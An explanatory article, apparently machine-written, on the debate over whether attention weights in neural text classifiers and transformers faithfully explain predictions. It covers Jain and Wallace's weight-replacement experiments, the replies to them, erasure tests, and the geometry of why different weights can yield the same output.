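# Can attention weights explain a model's prediction once they are separated from the parameters that compute them?

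## What are attention weights, and what would it mean for them to explain a prediction?

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that combines the representations of many words into one by taking a weighted average. The attention weights are the non-negative numbers used in that average. They sum to one, and the network computes a new set for every text. Because each weight corresponds to one word's position, researchers in natural language processing have often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text to explain the network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed this practice after replacing the weights of trained models with very different ones and seeing little change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the replacement weights were disconnected from the trained parameters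 that normally compute attention weights.

The attention mechanism comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems encoded a whole source sentence as a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, their network computed a weight for each source vector. They trained the component that computed these weights jointly with the rest of the system.

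### A text classifier with attention

Most of the 2019 dispute concerns a simpler model, a text classifier. It takes a text, such as a movie review, and outputs the probability that the text belongs to a class, such as "positive". The text is first split into a sequence of $T$ tokens, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks. An embedding matrix $E$ maps each token to a vector, which is the same wherever the token occurs.

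The encoder, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), then processes the tokens in order, carrying information from each position to the next. Jain and Wallace mostly used a bidirectional LSTM, which makes a second pass from right to left. The two passes together give a hidden state $h_t$ for position $t$. This state does not represent word $t$ alone. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that each such vector in their own encoder contains information about the whole sequence, with a strong focus on the words near position $t$.

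The attention module then gives each hidden state a score $s_t$, turns the scores into weights, and averages. A final layer converts the average into a prediction:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(s_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha).$$

The first formula is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. In the last formula, $\theta$ is a vector of trained parameters. For a yes-or-no task, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

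An invented review, "a dull film", has three tokens with scores 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16. If the hidden states have only two entries each, $(0, 1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, their weighted average is $(-1.64, 0.26)$. With $\theta = (2, 1)$ the dot product is $-3.02$, and $\sigma$ turns that into 0.05, the predicted probability that the review is positive.

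That leaves the scores. Two formulas for them are common. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the additive score, which in Jain and Wallace's notation is

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q),$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained parameters, $\tanh$ squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and $Q$ is a query: a vector for whatever the text has to be matched against. In question answering, $Q$ represents the question. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the scaled dot-product score,

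$$s_t = \frac{h_t\cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the length of the vectors. The division is there for the sake of training. If the entries of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $m$, so long vectors tend to produce large scores. Large scores push softmax towards putting nearly everything on one token, where the gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust parameters) become tiny.

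A movie review is a single text with no accompanying question, so the classifiers in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) use no query for such texts and compute attention scores from the hidden states alone. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that in this case the module amounts to a gate on each hidden state, and that its weights should not count as attention. But a gate still controls how much of each hidden state gets through, so calling the module a gate does not settle whether its weights explain a prediction.

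Machine-learning researchers also call a network's trained parameters its "weights", which invites confusion. The two are different kinds of thing:

| Trained parameters, the same for every text | Quantities the model computes anew for each text |
|---|---|
| embedding matrix $E$ | token embeddings |
| the encoder's internal matrices | hidden states $h_t$, and the query $Q$ where there is one |
| $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ (additive score) | scores $s_t$ and attention weights $\alpha_t$ |
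| $\theta$ | average $h_\alpha$ and prediction $\hat{y}$ |

Training changes attention weights only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters in the left-hand column. The dot-product score, in the form Jain and Wallace give, has no trained parameters of its own, so its weights depend entirely on the values the encoder gives $h_t$ and $Q$. With either formula, the model uses the hidden states both to compute the weights and as the vectors it averages with those weights.

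The classifier above has a single attention module and computes one set of weights per text, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes many. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers, each with eight parallel attention heads. Within a head, trained matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can read to determine where to attend, and the values carry the content. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Since every position has its own query, the weights of one head form a table, called the attention pattern, with a row for each position. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*,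 a joint talk by two of the former opponents, count about 160,000 such rows for a 100-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers of 40 heads.

### Why people read the weights as explanations

Jain and Wallace open with a movie review whose writer wondered after 15 minutes whether to leave the theater or sleep, and who later adds "what a waste of time". Their classifier gives the review a score of 0.01, which is firmly negative. In the heatmap of attention weights, "waste" stands out. Almost anyone who sees the heatmap will conclude that the model called the review negative largely because of that word.

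That reading has a basis in the arithmetic, since a hidden state with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to $h_\alpha$, the only input to the final layer. The weights also require no extra computation, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, adds that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training shapes them for the task. On that view, the model has learned to assign high weights where they help.

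Researchers used attention weights to interpret models from the beginning. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of its source vector, and they plotted the weights for sample translations. In one plot the French word "zone" lines up with "Area" in "European Economic Area", even though the French phrase reverses the word order. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that their design might also make models more interpretable. In 2016 Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", a sentence Jain and Wallace quote. People on both sides of the later dispute over whether attention explains predictions had made similar claims. Jain and Wallace concede in a footnote that one of them had presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability, and their list of papers with such claims includes one on medical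 coding that Wiegreffe co-wrote.

The inference from positions to words is weak. The heatmap colors the word "waste", but the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which the encoder has already mixed with information from the surrounding words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, an article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector would not mean that the word "movie" mattered, or at least not that word alone. The percentages are illustrative, but the problem affects any encoder that passes information between positions, and both sides in the dispute accept it.

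### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a weather system that predicts rain and gives the anger of the god of thunder as its reason. Nobody would find that plausible, but if the system really did base its forecasts on such a belief, the explanation would be faithful, and the system's designers would badly need to know about it.

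Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning. This may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users, because sensible-looking ones would signal a correct answer, but they would be unrelated to how the model reached any answer. Likewise, the fact that a human would have picked "waste" in the movie review, or "zone" and "Area", is evidence only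 of plausibility.

In discussing faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. This claim can be tested, for example by deleting the words marked as important and checking whether the prediction changes. It also rests on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and it is hard to reconcile with hidden states that blend many words.

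They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They think it is better to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the distinction and the idea of degrees. Faithfulness also remains hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and the verdicts can differ from one task or model to another.

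The 2019 dispute is mainly about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction. In a later reply to critics, which the 2023 talk summarizes, Jain acknowledged that the pair had assumed any explanation must be faithful without making this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that the criticism does not undermine work that offers attention only as a plausible rationale, whatever the experiments show about faithfulness.

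### Measuring a change in weights and a change in prediction

Testing whether different weights would give a different prediction takes two measures, one for each kind of difference. Both 2019 papers use the same pair. For predictions it is the total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions over the classes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|.$$

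If a model's prediction changes from 0.90 "positive" and 0.10 "negative" to 0.70 and 0.30, the total variation distance (TVD) is half of 0.20 + 0.20, or 0.20. With two classes, the TVD equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

The measure for attention weights builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_t p_t\ln(p_t/q_t)$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. KL is awkward as a distance. It depends on the order of $p$ and $q$, and it becomes infinite if $q$ puts zero on a token to which $p$ gives some weight. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $\bar\alpha = (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/2$:

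$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha].$$

Suppose the weights on three tokens change from $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. The average of the two distributions is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$. Each KL term is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.45)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.45)$, about 0.31, so the JSD is also about 0.31. The maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, which two distributions reach when no token has weight in both, as when one puts all its weight on "waste" and the other puts all its weight on "was". JSD ignores what the tokens are and where they appear, so moving weight to a neighboring word counts as much as moving it to the far end of the review, even though neighboring hidden states may hold much the same information.

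### Are the weights a primitive?

A shopper can explain a bill by listing the price of each item, without knowing how the shop set its prices. The prices are primitives in that explanation, meaning quantities it can take as given. An explanation of why the shop charges so much would also have to explain the prices.

Given the hidden states and the attention weights, one can compute the prediction without knowing anything about the attention module. Jain and Wallace accordingly describe the last stage of the model as a function of two arguments, $\hat{y}=\mathrm{Dec}(h,\alpha)$, and in one of their calculations they treat attention as a separate input to the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter deny that the weights are a primitive. In the trained model, $\alpha$ is itself a function of the hidden states, so the full expression is $\hat{y}=\mathrm{Dec}(h,\mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h,Q)))$, where $\phi$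 stands for either score function.

For every text that the intact model processes, the two expressions give the same number. They differ in what it means to ask how the prediction would have changed under other weights. In the first, $\alpha$ can take any value while $h$ stays fixed. In the second, the trained model has exactly one set of weights for a given text, and getting another set requires changing the parameters or breaking the connection. In a reply to critics, Jain granted that the attention model, and not the heatmap, is the valid primitive, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples.

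## What did the experiment that replaced the weights do, and what did it find?

Jain and Wallace trained each classifier in the ordinary way, then replaced its attention weights. They kept the hidden states and the final layer, but averaged the hidden states using weights chosen by a person or a search procedure. These weights are called detached because the attention module doesn't compute them. The base model is the ordinarily trained classifier, whose weights a researcher would normally show in a heatmap.

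Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction correspondingly. Wiegreffe and Pinter later named these requirements consistency and exclusivity.

Suppose a model gives the same output for a movie review whether its attention falls on "waste" or on "was". Someone who sees a heatmap of either version will hold the highlighted word responsible. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, and that the two heatmaps are equally plausible as explanations. This argument for exclusivity assumes that a prediction has one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject that assumption when the aim is only a plausible explanation.

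### Tasks and models

The experiments covered ten English datasets. The scores below are for the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) on test data. The two question-answering datasets use accuracy, and the rest use F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | whether a sentence from a movie review is positive | 19 | 0.81 |
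| IMDb | whether a whole movie review is positive | 179 | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.94 |
| AG News | world news or business news | 36 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | whether a hospital discharge summary has the code for diabetes | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | acute or chronic anemia, from a discharge summary | 2,188 | 0.92 |
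| CNN | which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news article | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI (three tasks) | the answer to a question about a very short story | 8, 67 and 421 | 1.0, 0.48 and 0.62 |
| SNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 14 | 0.78 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models for six of the binary tasks and got F1 scores within about 0.02 of the originals, so the base models are reproducible.

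Jain and Wallace compared the BiLSTM with simpler encoders. Their averaging encoder passes each token's embedding separately through a small trained layer, and attention then averages the results, so each weight applies to a single token. They also tried a convolutional encoder, which mixes each token with a few neighbors. Their firm conclusions are about the BiLSTM.

### Shuffling the weights

The simpler of the two replacement experiments is a permutation test. For each test text, Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states, attention weights and prediction as usual. They then randomly shuffled the weights across positions, kept the hidden states fixed, and computed the prediction again. They did this 100 times per text, measured each change in the prediction as a total variation distance (TVD), and recorded the median.

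In the previous section's invented review, "a dull film", the words had weights of 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16, and the model gave the review a 0.05 probability of being positive. Swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" raises that probability to 0.54, a TVD of about 0.50. Over all six possible orders of the weights, the median TVD is about 0.20. This toy model's prediction depends heavily on which word gets the large weight.

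The real classifiers often behaved differently. For the review with "what a waste of time", the median TVD was 0.006. Jain and Wallace plotted the median change for every text against the largest attention weight in that text, and found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference. In those cases a heatmap would highlight a word or two as the reason for the output, even though the model gives nearly the same output when the large weights fall on other words. Half of the shuffles moved the prediction further than the median, however, and some may have moved it a lot.

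One exception was the discharge summaries that the model labeled positive for diabetes, for which shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words, such as "diabetic", almost determine the prediction by themselves, so it drops when their weight moves to other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the same results, shuffling also tended to change predictions on the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the tasks.

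### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what a typical rearrangement does. To find out how different the weights could be without changing the prediction, Jain and Wallace searched for the extreme case. For one text, let $\hat\alpha$ be the base model's own weights and $\hat y$ its prediction. The search looks for $k$ new sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ that

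$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\mathrm{Dec}(h,\alpha^{(i)}),\,\hat y\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and the second rewards variety among the alternatives. The constraint keeps the prediction nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification, so a probability of 0.90 had to stay between 0.89 and 0.91. For question answering they set it to 0.05, because small changes across many possible answers can add up to a large TVD.

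They replaced the constraint with a penalty, 500 times the average amount by which the TVD exceeded $\varepsilon$, and ran a standard gradient-based optimizer. The optimizer adjusted the attention weights directly, left the trained parameters unchanged, and started afresh for each text. Each solution is therefore a per-instance adversary, a set of detached weights fitted to one text. For each text, they reported the largest JSD among the solutions that kept the TVD within $\varepsilon$.

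A search for weights that look different but give nearly the same prediction can fail. In "a dull film", no other word lowers the score nearly as much as "dull", so any weights that keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original must leave at least 60% of the total on "dull" and would produce much the same heatmap.

On the real datasets, the search succeeded for a large share of texts, and many of the JSDs were close to the maximum of 0.69. In the review from the start of the paper, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" and the score stayed at 0.01. For a review that begins "fantastic movie", very different weights changed the output by 0.004. Texts with one dominant weight were harder to attack, as Jain and Wallace had hoped, but only slightly, and every dataset had such texts for which very different weights gave the same prediction.

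Diabetes was again the exception. The JSDs were low for positive cases, so the search could not move the weights far without changing the diagnosis. It could do so for negative cases, where the summary contains no decisive word.

A high JSD can also make two explanations seem more different than they are. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights select another occurrence of the correct word. One bAbI example asks where Sandra is, after a story in which both John and Sandra travelled to the garden. A reader would still see "garden" highlighted, but in the sentence about John. In the "waste" example, the explanations do differ, because the adversarial weights highlight "was", which is not a reason to call a film bad.

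These results show that, for many individual texts, the final layer would have given the same answer under very different weights. The next section discusses how the hidden states and the final layer make this possible.

### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

The remaining experiment tested consistency without replacing any weights. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. The other used how far the prediction moved when each word was left out in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated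 ones.

For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.35. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put roughly two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Agreement was higher with the averaging encoder, in which each hidden state represents a single word, so part of the poor agreement in the BiLSTM comes from the encoder.

The gradient calculation also separated the weights from the module. An input word affects the output both through the hidden states that attention averages and through the attention weights. Jain and Wallace blocked the second route when they calculated gradients. They defend this as the natural choice because it measures the effect of changing a word while the weights stay fixed at the values shown in the heatmap. It leaves out any effect the word has by changing the weights. The leave-one-out test includes that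 effect, because the whole model runs again after each deletion and the module computes new weights. Agreement with attention was modest in that test too, so blocking the second route cannot be the only reason for the weak correlations.

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the weights, a weakness that Jain later acknowledged, according to Jain and Wiegreffe. Most words in a long review have tiny weights, and a disagreement about the order of two such words counts as much as a disagreement about the top two. Many of these small disagreements can lower τ even when the rankings agree on the words with large weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless found this part of the study convincing, partly because gradients and leave-one-out scores correlate well with each other. They criticized the detached weights instead.

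### Setting the weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, using a different kind of replacement. They removed attention from chosen positions and checked whether the model's decision changed. Because the encoder may already have mixed information from several words into each hidden state, they tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the hidden states, rather than the words, by importance.

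Their procedure sets one or more weights to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, and the final layer was not trained on vectors shrunk in this way. The resulting weights are the ones softmax would give if the scores at the zeroed positions were minus infinity and the other scores were unchanged. They are still detached weights, but unlike those from the adversarial search, they keep the proportions the module computed among the remaining positions.

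In "a dull film", erasing "dull" leaves weights of about 0.38 on "a" and 0.62 on "film". The probability of a positive review rises from 0.05 to 0.44. Despite this large change, the model still classifies the review as negative, so the erasure would not count as a decision flip, the outcome Serrano and Smith mostly relied on.

They trained 24 models on four datasets. One contained questions from Yahoo Answers sorted into ten topics, and the others contained reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp sorted into five or ten ratings. Half of the models attended directly to all the words of a text. The other half were hierarchical, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. In the hierarchical models, the tests erased only sentences. They built each design in three versions, with a recurrent encoder that reads the full sequence, with a convolutional encoder that reads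 only near neighbors, and with no encoder.

When Serrano and Smith erased one attention weight at a time, erasing the highest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more than erasing a random one. When it did not, the two weights were usually close. But the effects were often tiny even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged for more than 85% of texts on every dataset, even though these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer, so the top sentence is a substantial part of the text. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to determine the class, as when a question mentions sports more than once.

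They then erased items in order, from the highest weight down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared this order with a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. In models with encoders, the attention order usually needed fewer erasures than the random order, but the gradient orders often needed far fewer than attention. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the plain gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

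An appendix to the paper has a result more favorable to attention. When only one item was removed, the top item by attention flipped the decision more often than the top item by gradient in 14 of the 24 models. Gradients were better for choosing groups of items. Neither ranking finds the smallest possible group that flips the decision, which would require trying every combination. The comparison therefore shows that attention is not the best available ranking, but not how far it is from the ideal one.

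Many decisions flipped only very late, whatever order the weights were set to zero in. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020), a philosophical analysis of these studies, mentions cases where more than 90% of the weights could be set to zero without affecting the output. In models that attend to hundreds of words, the few large weights that stand out in a heatmap were often not enough to account for the decision. In those cases, even a correct explanation in terms of hidden states would have been too long for anyone to read.

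The encoder also made a large difference here. Decisions flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the useful signal over many positions, and they suggest that this partly explains Jain and Wallace's results too. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance that nobody should rely on alone, which is a milder judgment than the title *Attention is not Explanation*.

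Researchers still use the zeroing test, and its results sometimes support attention. *CVTA* (2026), on forecasting from irregularly sampled measurements, erased the three variables with the most attention and, separately, the three with the least. Erasing the least-attended variables had almost no effect on the forecasts, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That result is weak evidence, because erasing a weight already near zero barely changes the average, so the support has to come mainly from erasing the top three. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested attention in a detector of fake speech by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. The same mechanism passed on replayed recordings, with a correlation of 0.62, and failed on synthetic speech, with a correlation of −0.28 that was not statistically significant.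 The attention maps were equally stable in both settings, so the failure could not be detected from their stability.

### What Jain and Wallace conceded

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about which words matter, and they left open how strong a correlation would be strong enough. They tested only a handful of attention designs and no tasks with structured output, such as translation. Serrano and Smith warn that their own method may reveal little in tasks with a very large number of possible outputs, where almost any erasure might flip the decision. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly concerned encoder models used as classifiers. Its experiments shift 16–24% of the attention in language models such as GPT-2 to test whether the models' behavior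 changes in the predicted direction.

Jain and Wiegreffe recall that Jain agreed with the critics that a prediction may have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. The adversarial search cannot answer that question either, because it finds weights that would have led to the same output, whether or not the model could have produced them.

Jain and Wallace concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the parameters of the attention module. In the movie review, the trained module gave "waste" a high score, and it cannot favor "was" instead while its parameters stay fixed. They also did not check whether the module would produce a similar pattern for any other review. Wiegreffe and Pinter based their main objection on this gap.

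## Why can very different weights give the same prediction?

The final layer of a binary classifier reduces the averaged hidden state to a single number, and many different averages give the same number. The reason is easier to see with the final layer moved inside the average:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t z_t\Big),\qquad z_t=\theta\cdot h_t.$$

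The token logit $z_t$ is what the input to $\sigma$ would be if position $t$ had all the attention. It is positive if the hidden state there favors the positive class and negative if it favors the other. The attention score $s_t$ is a separate quantity that determines how much weight the position gets.

Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, two sets of weights give the same prediction exactly when their weighted sums of token logits are equal. Weights on $T$ tokens have $T-1$ degrees of freedom because they must sum to 1. Holding the weighted sum constant removes one more, so the weights that give the same prediction generally form a set of dimension $T-2$. An IMDb review of average length has 179 tokens, so this set has 177 dimensions.

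For any text of three or more tokens, other sets of attention weights give the same prediction, because softmax makes every weight positive, so each can be adjusted a little. How much the weights can change without affecting the prediction depends on the token logits.

### Two examples

Suppose three tokens have logits $(4,-2,1)$ and weights $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. The weighted sum is 2.2, and the predicted probability is 0.90. Any other weights $(a,b,c)$ with the same prediction must satisfy

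$$a+b+c=1,\qquad 4a-2b+c=2.2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $a=b+0.4$, and then $c=0.6-2b$. No weight can be negative, so $b$ runs from 0 to 0.3. The alternatives lie on a line segment from $(0.4, 0, 0.6)$ to $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$.

Infinitely many sets of weights give the same prediction, and in some of them the third token gets more weight than the first. But the first token always gets at least 0.4 of the weight, because the other two cannot produce a sum of 2.2 without it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights never exceeds 0.13. Allowing the prediction to change by 0.01, as Jain and Wallace's search did, raises that limit only to about 0.14.

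Now suppose the encoder has mixed the tokens so thoroughly that their logits are nearly equal, at $(2.3, 2.2, 2.1)$. With the same weights, the sum is 2.24 and the probability is 0.904. Moving all the weight to the second token changes the probability by only about 0.004, to 0.900, even though the JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.42. Any attention weights would give this model a probability between 0.891 and 0.909.

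Both examples have the same number of tokens and a one-dimensional set of exact alternatives, but they differ in the spread of their token logits. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so changing the weights can change the probability by at most a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest token logits.

The weights can vary even more when the prediction is confident, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its ends. The review containing "what a waste of time" had a score of 0.01, which corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. Any weights that keep the sum below about −3.9 keep the score under 0.02, which is within the search's tolerance.

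### Why some predictions resist the search

An average discharge summary in the Diabetes data has 1,858 tokens, so its alternatives have 1,856 dimensions, about ten times as many as for a movie review. Yet the summaries that the model labeled positive were the ones for which Jain and Wallace could not find very different weights. The first example suggests why. If the decisive tokens have logits of at most $M$, all other tokens have logits of at most $c$, and the weighted sum is $S$, then the decisive tokens need a total weight of at least

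$$\frac{S-c}{M-c}.$$

In the example this is $(2.2-1)/(4-1)=0.4$. If a few words such as "diabetic" nearly determine a positive diagnosis, as Jain and Wallace conjecture, then $c$ is low, and most of the weight must stay on those words. In a negative summary, weight can move freely among tokens that all point to "no diabetes".

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found the same fragility in their own models. Whenever they changed the weights on this dataset, the F1 score fell to 0, meaning the classifier correctly identified no positive cases.

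Having more possible outputs also leaves less freedom to change the weights without changing the prediction. With $K$ classes, the final layer computes $K$ numbers, and the prediction stays the same only if all the differences between them stay the same. That imposes $K-1$ conditions instead of one, so the alternatives generally have dimension $T-K$. This fits the effect of shuffling on the CNN questions, which Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out. But the number of outputs cannot be the whole reason, because even with a hundred possible answers, an article of 761 tokens would leave 661 dimensions. The answer also depends on which name the article supports, so hidden states for different names have to move the output in different directions.

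### How the encoder spreads the verdict

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so "was" has the same token logit in every review, whether or not the review is negative. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" can reflect the sentiment of the whole review. This is how the search could move attention weight from "waste" to "was" without changing the score.

The averaging encoder also makes attention agree better with other measures of importance, for a reason that follows from the arithmetic. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by a term that depends on that word, and by a factor common to all words. Leaving the word out, when the text has no query, changes the weighted sum by

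$$\frac{\alpha_t\,(S-z_t)}{1-\alpha_t},$$

which again contains the weight as a factor. In the classification tasks, the average agreement (Kendall's τ) between attention and gradients was 0.65 to 0.81 with this encoder, against 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM. A heatmap over an averaging encoder is thus closer to what readers take it to be, though it still omits the token logits.

Tutek and Šnajder measured how far a BiLSTM spreads the verdict. They gave each token all the attention in turn and recorded the probability of the predicted class, using texts that the model classified correctly. A value near 0.5 means that a typical token says little by itself. They also measured how much F1 the classifier lost when they shuffled its weights:

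| Dataset | Average probability from one token | F1 points lost by shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.89 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.81 | 14.1 |
| SST | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| IMDb | 0.63 | 13.4 |
| Anemia | 0.57 | 22.4 |

Except on 20 Newsgroups, shuffling the attention weights hurt performance less where single tokens contributed more to the prediction, as expected from the geometry. Penalizing the encoder during training for moving a hidden state far from its word's embedding increased the drop from shuffling on IMDb from 13 points to 43, while F1 with the trained weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Adding LSTM layers reduced the drop on IMDb from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, though the paper describes the result for deeper networks as preliminary.

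*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* measures how similar a text's hidden states are by averaging the cosine between each state and their mean. The average was 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs and at most 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Adding a training penalty on similarity lowered the average to 0.24 or less, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the outputs much more. Accuracy stayed close to the original on most datasets.

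Similar hidden states are only part of the explanation. Their average cosine similarity was higher for Diabetes (0.61) than for Anemia (0.46), yet in positive Diabetes cases the weights are hard to change without changing the prediction. A few states can have token logits far from all the others and still barely change the average, because it covers nearly 2,000 positions and the cosine ignores both the length of a state and its direction relative to $\theta$.

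### The same freedom in transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a corresponding result for attention heads. For each position, a head averages value vectors $v_1,\dots,v_T$ using one row of its attention pattern, $a_1,\dots,a_T$. Adding a change $\tilde a_t$ to each weight leaves the head's output exactly the same if

$$\sum_t \tilde a_t v_t=0,\qquad \sum_t \tilde a_t=0,\qquad a_t+\tilde a_t\ge 0\ \text{ for every } t.$$

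If the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the first condition gives $d_v$ equations and the second adds one, so the solution space has at least $T-d_v-1$ dimensions. The third condition limits only the size of the change, because softmax weights are positive and stay positive if the change is small enough. The binary classifier is the case $d_v=1$, with token logits in place of value vectors.

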